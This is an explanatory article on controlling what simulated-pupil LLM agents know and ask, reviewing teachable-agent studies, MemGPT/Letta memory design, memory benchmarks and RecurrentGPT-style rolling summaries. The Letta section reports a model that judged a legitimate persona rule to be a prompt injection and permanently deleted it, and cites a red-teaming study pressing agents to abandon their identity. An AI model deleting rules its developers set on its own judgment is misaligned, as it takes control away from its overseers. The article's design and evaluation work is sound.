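# Controlling What Language-Model Agents Know and Ask with Persistent Memory and Recurrent Prompting

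## The problem of making a capable model act as a beginner

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can set one up as an agent that carries out a task or plays a role over many steps. The goal of most research on such agents is to make them more capable, but a smaller body of work aims to make them act less capable. A trainee teacher who practises on a simulated pupil, or a student who learns a subject by explaining it to one, needs an agent that acts as if it knows less than the underlying model and keeps asking the questions a beginner would ask.

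Two kinds of technique aim to keep a model acting as a beginner over a long interaction. Persistent memory stores text so that it remains available after older conversation drops out of the model's context window. Recurrent prompting takes the summary and plan the model wrote at one step and includes them in its prompt at the next. Most of the direct evidence on whether an agent can stay a beginner comes from education, so applying it to other kinds of agent requires inference.

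The educational work centres on the teachable agent, a program that plays the pupil so that a human learns by teaching it. Teachable agents predate language models. In Betty's Brain, students taught a virtual pupil by drawing a concept map, a diagram of ideas and the links between them. SimStudent learned skills such as solving equations from a student's examples and instruction. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that students could learn from these systems by building explanations, tracking down the agent's misconceptions and revising how they taught, but only within well-defined domains. The systems also took a lot of work to build. *Teach AI How to Code* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that one SimStudent agent for simple algebra required more than a thousand lines of Java.

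Older agents could do only what a programmer or teacher had put into them, so nobody had to design limits on their knowledge. A language model has already learned the syllabus, so the designer has to keep that knowledge out of its answers. The literature review in *Chrysalis* (2025), which describes a system for comparing active teaching with passive learning, identifies two practical concerns from earlier work on teachable agents: constraining what the agent knows and keeping it in role for the whole conversation.

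### A pupil who cannot update the range

Suppose a pupil is learning binary search, a method for finding a value in a sorted list. The program tracks the range of positions where the value might be, looks at the middle item, and discards the half that cannot contain the value. In the list 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 44, 57, a search for 44 looks first at 20. Since 20 is too small, the program moves the lower end of the range to the position just after it. The next middle item is 44, and the search ends. The pupil can write a loop in Python and knows that the method keeps halving the list, but does not know which end of the range to move or where to move it.

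That is plain ignorance. A misconception is something else, a systematic wrong belief or procedure that produces predictable errors. A pupil with a misconception about the range might move the wrong end every time. Looking for 44, this pupil would keep the half *below* 20 and end up reporting that 44 is not in the list. (With that rule the search only ever finds the value at the very first midpoint.)

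To turn a language model into either pupil, a designer usually starts with a system prompt, instructions that come before the conversation and set the model's role and rules. The prompt can include a knowledge profile, a written description of what the simulated person knows, does not know and wrongly believes. The system prompt and the conversation must both fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at one time. Early context windows were small. In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) estimated that GPT-4 as first released could hold about 140 chat messages.

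Writing "you do not understand how to update the range" into a system prompt does not remove that knowledge from the model, which can still write a correct binary search. The designer can only hope to shape the agent's stated knowledge, meaning what it shows in its words and answers, rather than what the underlying model could produce. Competence leakage here means that an agent's answers contain knowledge or reasoning beyond its profile.

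### Fifteen novices teach GPT-4

In 2023, Jin and colleagues at KAIST and Stanford encountered competence leakage in an exploratory study they ran before building their own system. They recruited 15 people on campus who could read and write short Python programs but were unfamiliar with binary search. The participants studied Khan Academy material on the algorithm and solved two exercises by putting scrambled lines of code in order. They then taught a chatbot to write code for the same two problems and filled in a survey.

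The chatbot was GPT-4 with a system prompt containing instructions to be almost exactly the pupil described above. The prompt described a first-year computer engineering student who knew basic syntax such as `while` and `if`, but did not know why the array has to be sorted or understand how to update the pointers (the two ends of the range) on each pass through the loop. It also limited every reply to three sentences and barred the model from saying that it could help.

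Jin and colleagues then sorted the messages from 31 dialogues by type. The two most important broad categories are knowledge-telling and knowledge-building. Knowledge-telling means putting into words what one already knows, with little checking or elaboration, as when a teacher says "compare the target with the middle item and drop half the list." Knowledge-building means going past the material by noticing one's own error, connecting the idea to something else, or working out an example that the lesson did not supply. A teacher does this when they have to work out what would happen if someone swapped the two update lines. Education researchers care about the difference because knowledge-building teaches the teacher more.

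| Type of message | Pupil (GPT-4) | Human teachers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining or paraphrasing known material | 133 | 61 | 194 |
| Asking for help | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Thought-provoking questions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All knowledge-telling | 134 | 110 | 244 |
| All knowledge-building | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| All messages | 292 | 254 | 546 |

Only 15 of the messages, under 3%, built any knowledge. The chatbot wrote 12 of them, all in the class that covers realising one's own mistakes and drawing new inferences. The humans, who were supposed to be the ones learning, wrote the other three.

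Two-thirds of the participants said that the pupil's competence made the session awkward. It began by asking for help, as instructed, but after a few exchanges it was answering far too well for a beginner. "He is so much smarter than me," said one participant, who felt that the pupil seemed to fill in knowledge the participant was unsure about. Another compared it to a teaching assistant testing a student. Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's extensive prior knowledge and its tendency to correct itself. The table supports this explanation. The pupil made twice as many explanatory statements as its teachers, which left them less to explain.

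One reproduced exchange shows how poorly the model played a beginner. The pupil explains, correctly, that binary search relies on middle items, which mean little in an unsorted list. The teacher approves and asks what comes next. The pupil then sets out the start and end pointers, finds the midpoint, and says which pointer moves there in which case. In two replies it has explained both of the things that, according to its system prompt, it did not understand, and the teacher has explained neither in the lines printed.

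Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The dialogues averaged about 18 messages, far fewer than the 140 or so that GPT-4's context window could hold, and the pupil's messages were at most three sentences long. The list of gaps was therefore almost certainly in the window the whole time. Better memory helps when a model has lost an instruction, which probably didn't happen here.

The pupil's questions had a different problem. It asked for help 91 times but never asked anything that would make a teacher think harder. When one participant explained that sorted arrays reduce the number of calculations, without saying how or why, the pupil accepted this and moved on. A real beginner might have been stuck at that point, but GPT-4 did not need the missing part of the explanation.

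The model is probably not responsible for all of the shortage of knowledge-building. The study had no comparison group teaching a human or a better-constrained pupil, and Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who teach other people also tend to tell what they know without building on it. The 15 messages show what happened with this pupil, but not how much its competence contributed to the shortage. The leak is evident without a comparison group, since the prompt named the gaps and the pupil filled them.

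### When the pupil writes correct code

In *Learning-by-Teaching with ChatGPT*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from teaching such a pupil. The participants were 41 university students with basic C++ skills. Their task was to produce a program that finds every way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal, known as the eight queens puzzle. All of them watched the same three instructional videos. Then 20 students spent up to an hour guiding a GPT-4 "student" until its code passed an automatic checker, while the other 21 wrote their own code.

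Their prompt followed a psychological model of how students seek help, from noticing that they need it to reacting to the answer. The team took no special steps to limit what the model knew. They reasoned that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up, and that these mistakes would look like a beginner's and give the students something to correct.

The students who taught did better on several measures. After adjustment for earlier scores, they averaged 11.86 out of 15 on a knowledge test, against 10.53 for the others. When they wrote solutions in pseudocode (a plain-language sketch of a program), they scored 4.13 out of 5 for clarity, against 3.17. They also reported more confidence in their ability and more use of study strategies. Their advantage in readability was significant too, but it was only 0.12 points, and the reported standard errors are implausibly small for groups of about 20 with such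 widely spread scores, so the readability result deserves little weight.

Correctness was the exception, with the teaching group scoring 3.79 and the students who had written their own code 3.82. Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT tends to produce correct code, so students lose the chance to practise finding bugs. The checker's records fit that explanation, since the teaching group needed 1.95 submissions on average and the others 2.90. The design depended on ChatGPT making accidental mistakes, and it apparently did not make them often enough.

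I would not rely heavily on either half of this result to judge whether a beginner-like pupil helps. Participants took no debugging test, so the weak effect on error correction is inferred from the correctness scores. One group spent its hour with GPT-4 while the other worked alone, so the gains could come from working with a capable model in any role. The team also did not analyse the dialogues, so we don't know how much like a beginner the pupil behaved.

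The preprint recommends GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 for training error correction because it makes more errors and so might train the skill better, but the team did not test this. The journal version, *Learning by teaching with ChatGPT* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), keeps the finding about error correction but advises designers to plan the errors carefully. That is better advice, because the model needs to make mistakes in the material being taught, and a weak model may make them elsewhere. *LLMs Protégés* (Kucharavy, 2025) tried planned errors in an introductory algorithms class, with a model prompted to err on the course material. Students who successfully diagnosed its errors gained an average of 0.72 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The result is preliminary, and these students may well have been stronger to begin with.

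The 2023 and 2024 experiments both used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so their numbers are out of date. Making a model act as a beginner has probably become harder since then, because newer models know more and make fewer beginner's mistakes by accident.

### Three properties of a controlled pupil

Jin and colleagues used the formative study to identify three properties that a simulated learner needs. One of these, reconfigurability, is how precisely a designer can set how well the agent answers questions and solves problems. For the binary search pupil, a designer can remove the range update and leave the idea of halving intact, or replace the range update with the wrong-end misconception.

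Persistence is how constant the agent's knowledge level stays until someone teaches it something relevant. A persistent pupil does not correct its own misconception halfway through a conversation, and a joke or a stray fact about French does not make it better at searching lists. (Persistent *memory* is a way of storing text. An agent can have plenty of it and still fail to keep a steady knowledge level.)

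Adaptability is how well the agent takes in what the teacher tells it. Once the teacher explains that the lower end moves to just past the midpoint when the middle item is too small, the agent should be able to use that rule, even ten messages later.

The last two properties are in tension because the pupil's knowledge must change in response to the right lesson and nothing else. Adaptability is also hard to observe without persistence. If GPT-4 suddenly writes a correct update, the teacher cannot tell whether the explanation worked or the model used knowledge it already had. One check is to teach the pupil something false and see whether it still gives the right answer.

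Jin and colleagues made asking good questions a design goal separate from this list. That seems right, because a pupil could have a steady gap in its knowledge and never ask about it.

### How a need became a capability

A common claim in writing on this subject is that designers can already control precisely what a model knows and asks when it acts as a beginner. The claim is worth tracing to its sources.

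In 2023 Jin and colleagues wrote that "we need precise control" of a teachable agent's behaviour, such as its knowledge level and question-asking. They listed earlier designs that give language models abilities such as memory, role-playing and reasoning. For memory they cited *MemGPT*, whose agent edits its own stored notes, and *RecurrentGPT* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), whose program rewrites a summary at each step. They said their own work differed from all of these because it would limit a model's knowledge, while the earlier designs had pursued expert-level performance.

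The 2024 preprint by Chen and colleagues has a sentence very similar to the one by Jin and colleagues, but with a different verb. Chen and colleagues write that the knowledge levels and questioning of agents built on language models can be "precisely controlled", citing *MemGPT* and *RecurrentGPT*. The rest of the sentence cites the same five papers on reasoning and role-playing that Jin and colleagues had cited, in the same groups. The most likely explanation is that a statement of what the field needed became a statement of what it had, while the references stayed the same. Later in the preprint, Chen and colleagues write that "there is a need" for precise control.

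Of the two cited papers, the one by Packer and colleagues offers little support for the stronger version. It tested whether an agent could answer questions about earlier chats, open a conversation with a remark that drew on what it had learned about the user, answer questions from a large collection of documents, and follow chains of lookups in which one value is the key to the next. In all of these tests, the agent does better by finding more information. None requires it to hold back something the model knows, and none scores the questions of a learner. The closest evidence is a passing remark that plain GPT-4, the comparison model, "correctly limits itself" to answering from the documents it is given. But that was a factual task, which differs from playing a pupil who must fail to see an obvious line of code.

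Zhou and colleagues tested their program on fiction. Readers compared pairs of generated novels of roughly 3,000 or 6,000 words and judged which was more interesting and which was more coherent. In small user studies, writers found the program more controllable than ordinary writing assistants because they could read and edit its summaries and plans. This gave them an author's control over where a story goes next, but the experiments didn't test whether a character could stay ignorant while a reader tried to teach it.

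Neither paper supports the claim. They do support the narrower but still useful claim that a system can keep chosen text available to a model long after the original conversation would have overflowed its context window. A knowledge profile is text, so this could keep the profile in context. However, GPT-4 explained the range update in the formative study even though its profile was in context.

Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence on how precisely a simulated pupil can be controlled. They later built a pupil that answers only from a stored record of what it has learned, but still found it hard to write a record that would make the pupil solve or fail a particular problem, because small changes in wording changed the model's behavior.

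## MemGPT and memory that the agent edits itself

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the oldest messages usually drop out first. Packer and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, built MemGPT so that a model could save what it needed before that happened and fetch it later. They took the idea from operating systems, which can run programs that need more memory than the computer has by moving data between memory and disk. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to the memory and a database to the disk, and the language model itself moves text between them.

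### What the model sees and what it has to look up

MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. The first part contains the system instructions, which explain the memory system and list the functions the model can call. The model cannot change these instructions. The second part is the working context, a fixed-size block for important facts about the user and the persona the agent is playing. The model can write to this block only by calling a function. The rest of the window is a queue of recent messages, system alerts, and function results. The first slot in the queue holds a summary of the messages that have already left it.

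MemGPT has two stores outside the context window. Recall storage is a log of all messages, which MemGPT keeps automatically and the model can search. Archival storage is a database where the model can save and look up text of any length. Text in either store can affect an answer only after a search copies it into the window.

A function call is text that the model writes in a fixed format. A program checks that the call is valid, runs the function, and adds the result or an error message to the window. The model can also set a flag to run again immediately, which lets it do several searches before it replies. In an example from Packer and colleagues, a user mentions that her boyfriend James baked her a birthday cake, and the agent adds "Boyfriend named James" to its working context. When she later says they broke up, the agent calls a replace function that changes the line to "Ex-boyfriend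 named James". When she mentions a trip to Six Flags, an amusement park, the agent searches recall storage and finds three old messages about it.

An ordinary program called the queue manager tracks how full the window is. With the example settings in the paper, it inserts a "memory pressure" warning when the window is 70% full, so that the model can save anything important. At 100%, it removes enough messages to free half the window, then generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.

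### The pupil runs out of room

GPT-4 as first released could read 8,192 tokens, or word fragments. Suppose the binary search pupil runs on that model, with 1,000 tokens of instructions and about 50 tokens per message (the figures Packer and colleagues used in their estimates). The warning would come after about 95 messages, and the eviction would come after about 140 and remove about 80 of them. In practice both would come sooner, because the working context and the alerts also take up space. If the lessons were as long as those Jin and colleagues recorded, the first eviction would come after roughly eight in a row.

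Suppose the teacher explained the rule for moving the lower end of the range in message 30. When the warning arrives, the pupil might add that rule to its working context, which keeps it in view. If the pupil saves nothing, message 30 leaves the window, and the summary might retain "we discussed how to update the range" but lose the rule itself. Such losses can build up as a system summarises its own summaries. The teacher's exact words are still in recall storage, but the pupil has to search with a query that finds them.

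The knowledge profile could go in any of the same places:

| Where the profile is | Who can change it | After the eviction |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Developer | Still in view |
| Working context | Agent | Still in view, as the agent last left it |
| Message queue | Nobody, but old messages drop out | Gone, except for what the summary keeps |
| Recall storage | Nobody, since it is an automatic log | Complete, but out of view until a search |
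| Archival storage | Agent | Complete, but out of view until a search |

The two external stores are poor places for a profile because the pupil would have to look up what it does not know before each answer, and agents often skip such lookups. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that made no memory calls in 114 turns, even though it had four relevant notes in a memory store, working tools for reading them and written guidance on using memory. When the software put notes directly into the context, agents also started to look up, correct and delete notes.

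Automatic search has a different weakness: it often misses relevant facts that the question doesn't mention. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested memory systems with a fact that a user had mentioned many sessions earlier. Most systems recalled it almost perfectly when asked directly. When the right answer depended on the fact but the question did not mention it, the fact reached the model in only 0.8% to 12% of runs, depending on the system and the search method. One system could recall a tree-nut allergy on request, but then recommended macarons. *MemAudit* (2026) likewise found that evidence was often in the store but the system's normal search could not retrieve it. A teacher's request to "write the loop" is similarly indirect because it doesn't mention the pupil's gaps. The profile should therefore go in the system instructions or the working context, where the model sees it every time.

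### When the agent rewrites its own profile

A profile in the working context might include the line "I do not know which end of the range to move." After a good lesson, the pupil should replace that line, just as the agent in the example updated its note about James. If the pupil could never replace it, it would stay a beginner no matter what its teacher said.

But the pupil can make the same call without having had the lesson. MemGPT checks that a function call is well formed, but not whether anyone taught the pupil what it writes down. With a writable profile, the GPT-4 pupil that leaked the range update to its teachers could also have recorded it as something it knew. It would then have read this mistake before each later answer. The old line would probably survive in recall storage, inside the logged function call, where a developer could find it but the pupil would have no reason to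 look. This follows from how MemGPT works, but Packer and colleagues did not test it.

An agent can delete a legitimate rule from its own persona. Letta, the company that has run the MemGPT project since 2024, describes one such case in a run of Context-Bench V2, its benchmark for how well agents use and maintain their memories. Anthropic's model Sonnet-5 came across a standing rule in its persona, judged it to be "exactly the shape of a prompt injection" (text that an attacker plants to take control of a model), and permanently removed it. An instruction to misunderstand a simple loop might look just as suspicious to a capable model, so a profile should probably explain why the pupil has such gaps in understanding.

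Weaker models in the benchmark tend to make the opposite mistake and add new notes without removing the old ones. In one task, memory already held three dated corrections about ordering for an office when a new complaint arrived. Fable-5 wrote a general rule, while GPT-5.6-Luna added a fourth dated correction. A pupil that did this would end up with contradictory entries in its profile, one that it cannot update the range and one that it can.

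### Read-only blocks and versioned files

Letta's software replaced the single working context with memory blocks. According to Letta's documentation page *Memory blocks (core memory)*, each block has a label, a description, text and a size limit, and always stays in the context window. Agents can edit blocks by default, but a developer can mark a block as read-only so that only the developer can change it.

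Blocks are also easy to overwrite by accident. The documentation warns that when a program sets a block's value, the new text replaces everything that was there. If two programs write to the same block at once, the later write replaces the earlier one. In a 2025 post, Letta gave developers a sample "rethink" tool that lets an agent replace a whole block. If a profile listed ten gaps, an agent using that tool to update one could drop the other nine.

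Making the profile read-only prevents this, but then the pupil cannot record what it learns. One solution is to use two blocks, a read-only one for the starting profile and a writable one for what the teacher has taught since. The pupil could still write untaught material in the second block, and would have to work out which block to follow when the two conflict. Another solution is to make both blocks read-only for the pupil and have a separate program update them after checking the lesson. Letta's software allows this, because outside scripts can edit blocks. Letta's *MemGPT agents (legacy)* describes a second version of MemGPT in which a background agent already does some of the memory editing. This approach depends on how well the script or background agent can judge a lesson.

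Letta has since dropped much of MemGPT's original design. In October 2025 it removed the run-again flag and the special function for sending messages, because newer models can carry out several steps without them. In February 2026 it moved its coding agent's memory into text files tracked with git, a version-control system. According to Letta's current documentation, *MemFS*, all Letta agents now use this approach. Files in the main memory folder, such as `persona.md`, go into the system prompt on every turn, and the agent opens other files when it needs them.

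The version history helps with a simulated pupil because a developer can see when the pupil rewrote its profile and restore the earlier text. The move to files also brought a new risk, because an agent can move files in and out of the part of memory that always loads. A pupil could move its profile out of that part and no longer see it by default, even though the text is unchanged. The read-only setting still exists. According to Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem*, a set of instructions for agents, an agent cannot change that setting or modify a file that has it. Anyone relying on this for a pupil would need to check that it also stops the agent from moving the file.

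*MemMachine* (2026) objects that MemGPT's memory management can add delay and depends on the model's own decisions. Some newer systems train the model to make those decisions well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 for *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, and they describe models as increasingly learning to manage memory through training. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) traces the same change, from systems that rely on prompts and fixed rules to systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. One of these, Mem-α, trains an agent to handle all of its memory construction.

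Such training would help a simulated pupil only if it rewarded the model for saving just what the teacher explained. A model rewarded for correct answers learns to save whatever improves its answers, including things that nobody has taught the pupil.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SoMem, a system that comes closer to what a pupil needs. Its agent can reorganise and rewrite its notes but cannot alter the original records of the conversation. Each statement in the notes must cite the records that support it. A program checks every edit and keeps the old notes if the new ones cite a record that doesn't exist. In a pupil's notes, "I know how to update the range" would therefore have to cite a message. The program does not check that the message teaches the range update, so a pupil could cite an unrelated remark.

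### What the original experiments measured

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT's recall with a task they called deep memory retrieval. They took Multi-Session Chat, a set of conversations in which people kept to an assigned persona over five sessions of about a dozen messages each, and added a sixth session with a single question about the earlier ones. They instructed a language model to write questions whose answers were in the earlier sessions but not in the persona summaries. In the example they gave it, two people plan to go surfing and eat at a Taco Bell by the beach, and one later asks where they had lunch.

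The comparison models saw a summary of the five sessions. MemGPT could search the full text. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Correct with a summary | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

These gains are large, but the baselines were easy to beat. Five sessions of a dozen messages come to about 60 messages. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4 could fit more than twice that many in its context and GPT-4 Turbo about 2,600, so both could have read the entire conversation. The results show that searching the text works better than reading a lossy summary of it, but not that MemGPT works better than giving the model the full text.

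The instructions differed too, with MemGPT's prompt asking for a "best guess" while the comparison models had to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information. The judge's instructions listed "I don't remember" as an example of a wrong answer. A guess at a restaurant's name is rarely correct, so this probably explains little of the gap. The scoring matters more for anyone who wants to use the result as evidence about simulated beginners, because a beginner often has to admit ignorance, which this test counts as a failure.

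The second experiment tested whether the agent could open a new session with an engaging message. Packer and colleagues scored each opener by its similarity to the facts in the persona and to a human-written opener. On the first of two persona measures, MemGPT scored 0.868 with GPT-4, 0.857 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.830 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.800 for the human openers. The published results include no model without MemGPT, so we can't tell from them how much the memory system contributed. MemGPT's openers also tended to be longer and to cover more of the persona than the human ones, which may partly explain their higher scores. An agent that withheld some of the persona facts would probably have scored lower.

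The paper addresses the model's prior knowledge in a test on Wikipedia articles. The judge accepted an answer only if it came with a supporting passage, to make sure that the answer came from the documents and not from the model's training. This is a reasonable check on a research assistant, but a model that already knew the answer could still pass by finding a passage that supports it.

### Current scores on long-term memory tests

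Many memory papers now report scores on two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Both ask questions about long conversation histories spread over many sessions. The usual versions have 1,540 and 500 questions. The best scores are high:

| System | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Zero Memory* (August 2026) | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| *MemStrata* (October 2026) | 95% | 90.91% |
| *EnSIMem* (September 2026) | 92.8% | – |

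*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes both benchmarks as nearly saturated. All eight main models it tested on LongMemEval scored between 92.2% and 95.6%. *MemStrata* (2026) got its results with a locally run model of 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *EnSIMem* (2026) reached the same LongMemEval score with each of two grading models.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Mem0, a widely used system that extracts facts from conversations and stores them in databases, scores 92.5% on LoCoMo in the table in *Agent Zero Memory*, 80.32% in Fu and colleagues' table, and 65.3% in the table in *EnSIMem*. The figures come from different tests, and a different underlying model or judge can change a score a lot.

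Fu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running seven memory systems on the same model, GPT-6 Luna. On LoCoMo, SoMem came first with 88.96%, and MemoryOS, which like MemGPT borrows from operating systems, came last with 56.23%. Giving the model the whole conversation without a memory system scored 84.22%, higher than five of the seven systems. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports a similar result on LongMemEval. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best memory system scored 65.6%, and the full history scored 66.6%. An agent may not need a memory system to recall what the teacher said if the tutoring session fits in its context window.

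None of these percentages measures whether an agent can hold back something it knows. Letta (2025) makes a narrower criticism of LoCoMo, that it tests retrieval rather than how an agent manages its memory over time. The closest test of holding back is the abstention category, one of ten in BEAM, another benchmark that Fu and colleagues used. It tests whether a system declines to answer when the conversation does not contain the information. Abstention scores ranged from 17.5% to 42.5% across the seven memory systems and the full conversation. SoMem had the best overall score on BEAM but scored only 23.75% on abstention, compared with 32.5% for the full conversation.

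Those results are poor, even though the task is easier than the pupil's. When a fact is missing from the conversation, the model usually can't know it and only has to avoid making something up, whereas to play the binary search pupil it has to withhold an answer it knows is right.

### Keeping the profile in view and getting the model to follow it

A simulated pupil needs its profile in the context window and must follow it. MemGPT and its successors are built to meet the first requirement. When a pupil reveals something it should not know, a developer can tell which requirement was not met by checking whether the profile was in the model's input for that reply.

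The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that tie memory to action, and some recent experiments directly measure the gap between the two. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave 16 systems long histories in which users revealed 1,000 preferences, then tested each preference in two ways. One test asked about it outright, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other set a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy.

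With the full history in its context, GPT-4o-mini recalled 83.7% of the preferences that users had stated openly. Averaged over all the ways users revealed preferences, it acted on only 16.3% of those it recalled. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a much stronger model, recalled 99.3% of the openly stated ones and acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. Memory systems helped GPT-4o-mini act on more of what it recalled. Adding Mem0, for example, raised the share from 16.3% to 54.6%, perhaps because a short list of facts is easier to use than a long transcript. This is a reason to keep a pupil's profile short and separate from the conversation.

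Letta's version of MemGPT recalled 89.5% of the preferences that users had stated openly but only 14.3% of those that came up in passing. A pupil with the same memory might miss a rule that its teacher mentioned while explaining something else. But Feng and colleagues ran all the memory systems on GPT-4o-mini, and a current model would probably do better.

The study is only indirect evidence about pupils, because acting on a preference means adding something to an answer rather than leaving something out, as a list of gaps requires. Role-playing is a closer match. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) tested memory systems for fictional characters in long dialogues. Even the best system scored 20.1 points lower at using a fact in character than at answering a question about it. The researchers examined 100 of that system's failed replies, focusing on cases where the character had failed to use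 a memory. In 36 of them, the memory had never reached the model that wrote the reply. Better storage or search could fix those, but the other 64 need a different explanation.

Even a profile that stays in context can influence an agent less as a conversation goes on. In Letta's *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026), one model played a user who spent up to 20 turns pressing an agent to abandon its identity and memories. The agent's persona was in its system prompt. Agents often responded correctly at first but reverted to the underlying model's usual behaviour after repeated pressure.

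## Recurrent prompting and summaries rewritten at each step

MemGPT lets the model decide when to save something. A recurrent prompting program makes the model rewrite its notes at every step, so a pupil built this way cannot skip an update. However, any line in the notes can be lost in any rewrite.

### The loop in RecurrentGPT

Zhou and colleagues modelled RecurrentGPT on the long short-term memory network, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries lists of numbers forward from each item to the next. RecurrentGPT carries ordinary text forward instead. One step of the loop is:

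oₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁ = RecurrentGPT(oₜ, xₜ, hₜ, cₜ, θ, P)

The subscript *t* counts the steps.

| Symbol | Meaning | What happens at each step |
|---|---|---|
| o | Content, a paragraph of 200 to 400 words | The model writes a new one |
| x | Plan for the next paragraph, 3 to 5 sentences | The model writes three, and a person (or a prompt standing in for one) picks one |
| h | Short-term memory, a summary of 10 to 20 sentences | The model rewrites it |
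| c | Long-term memory, a database covering all earlier paragraphs | The program adds the new paragraph and retrieves a few relevant old ones |
| θ | The language model's parameters | Nothing |
| P | The prompt template | Nothing, apart from filling in its blanks |

The program searches the long-term memory with the current plan as its query. Old passages unrelated to the plan stay in the database and are left out of the model's prompt. For the short-term memory, the prompt includes instructions to discard what is no longer relevant, add what is useful and keep the summary within its length limit.

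In their comparison of generated novels, Zhou and colleagues used 20 novels per genre and three annotators for each. These are the results for coherence in science fiction, in percent:

| RecurrentGPT compared with | Preferred RecurrentGPT | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT continuing from its recent text | 86.5 | 14.3 |
| RE³, which writes from an outline | 65.7 | 28.5 |
| DOC, which controls the outline more closely | 59.3 | 38.1 |
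| RecurrentGPT without short-term memory | 65.1 | 31.0 |
| RecurrentGPT without long-term memory | 71.3 | 27.8 |

The first pair adds up to more than 100, and the paper does not explain why. Both kinds of memory seem to make a story more coherent. The abstract makes a stronger claim, text of any length "without forgetting", but the experiments could not establish this. A 6,000-word novel takes only 15 to 30 steps at 200 to 400 words each. The annotators judged whole stories, and nobody checked whether a particular sentence in the summary was still there at the end.

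### Recursive summaries of a conversation

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, used a simpler loop for chatbots. At the end of each session, the model writes a new memory:

Mᵢ = LLM(Sᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, Pₘ)

Here Sᵢ is the session that has just ended, Mᵢ₋₁ is the previous memory, and Pₘ is a prompt that asks the model to combine the two in at most 20 sentences. The first memory, M₀, is "none". The chatbot then replies using the latest memory and the current session. This memory is a rolling summary, which a model repeatedly rewrites to absorb new conversation. The model does not reread old transcripts, so a fact mentioned only in session 1 can reach M₄ only if M₁, M₂ and M₃ all kept it.

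The experiments used Multi-Session Chat, the same source of conversations as MemGPT's recall test, and CareCall, a set of Korean health check-ins in which details such as a person's diet change between sessions. Human judges rated the consistency of replies in the fifth session from 0 to 2:

| What GPT-3.5 worked from | Multi-Session Chat | CareCall |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.32 | 1.43 |
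| MemoryBank, which summarises each session and then merges the summaries | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| A rolling summary | 1.45 | 1.70 |

The rolling summary clearly beat the full conversation, even though it all fitted in the context window. Its lead over MemoryBank was small. Adding a rolling summary also raised GPT-4o's consistency score on Multi-Session Chat from 82 to 93 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4.

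Wang and colleagues also checked the final memories of 100 dialogues by hand. They found invented facts in 2.7% of the content, confused relationships in 3.2% and missing details in 3.9%. In one case, a user named *The Social Dilemma* as the best film they had seen on Netflix, but the memory recorded that the user enjoyed watching TV, reading and listening to music. An error rate under 10% may be fine for a companion chatbot. But the fifth session comes after only four rewrites, and a tutoring program that updates its summary after every message would make that many within minutes.

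Later work with more rewrites was less encouraging. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from solved puzzles and keep revising them over repeated passes through the puzzles. They used 33 puzzles that the model could solve without lessons in at least one of ten attempts. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% with the lessons from the first pass and 38.5% with those from the tenth. The model had seen correct solutions throughout, so bad source material doesn't explain the fall.

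In another test by the same team, on simulated household tasks, notes that a model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes it wrote from all the material at once. A tutoring program that still has the full transcript should therefore write each new summary from the transcript rather than from the previous summary.

### Three rewrites of the binary search pupil

Adding the teacher's latest message as an input adapts RecurrentGPT's loop to the binary search pupil. The content becomes the pupil's reply, and the plan becomes what the pupil intends to ask next. The short-term memory holds the knowledge profile and a rule about asking questions. The run below is invented, but each rewrite follows the instructions in RecurrentGPT's prompt.

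| Step | What the teacher does | Line about the range | Line about questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Does not know which end of the range to move or where to move it | Asks why whenever an explanation skips a reason |
| 1 | Explains why the list must be sorted | Does not yet know how to update the range | Asks why when something is unclear |
| 2 | Names the two ends `low` and `high` | Is learning how to update the range | Asks questions |
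| 3 | Shows how to find the midpoint | Is learning sorted lists, midpoints and range updates | – |

The teacher has never explained how to update the range, but by step 3 the summary lists range updates alongside two topics the teacher did cover. The summary isn't strictly false, since a pupil in a lesson on binary search is learning how to update the range. But "is learning" could describe a pupil who has no idea how to do this or one who has nearly learned it, so if the teacher now asks for the loop, little in the summary would lead a capable model to get it wrong.

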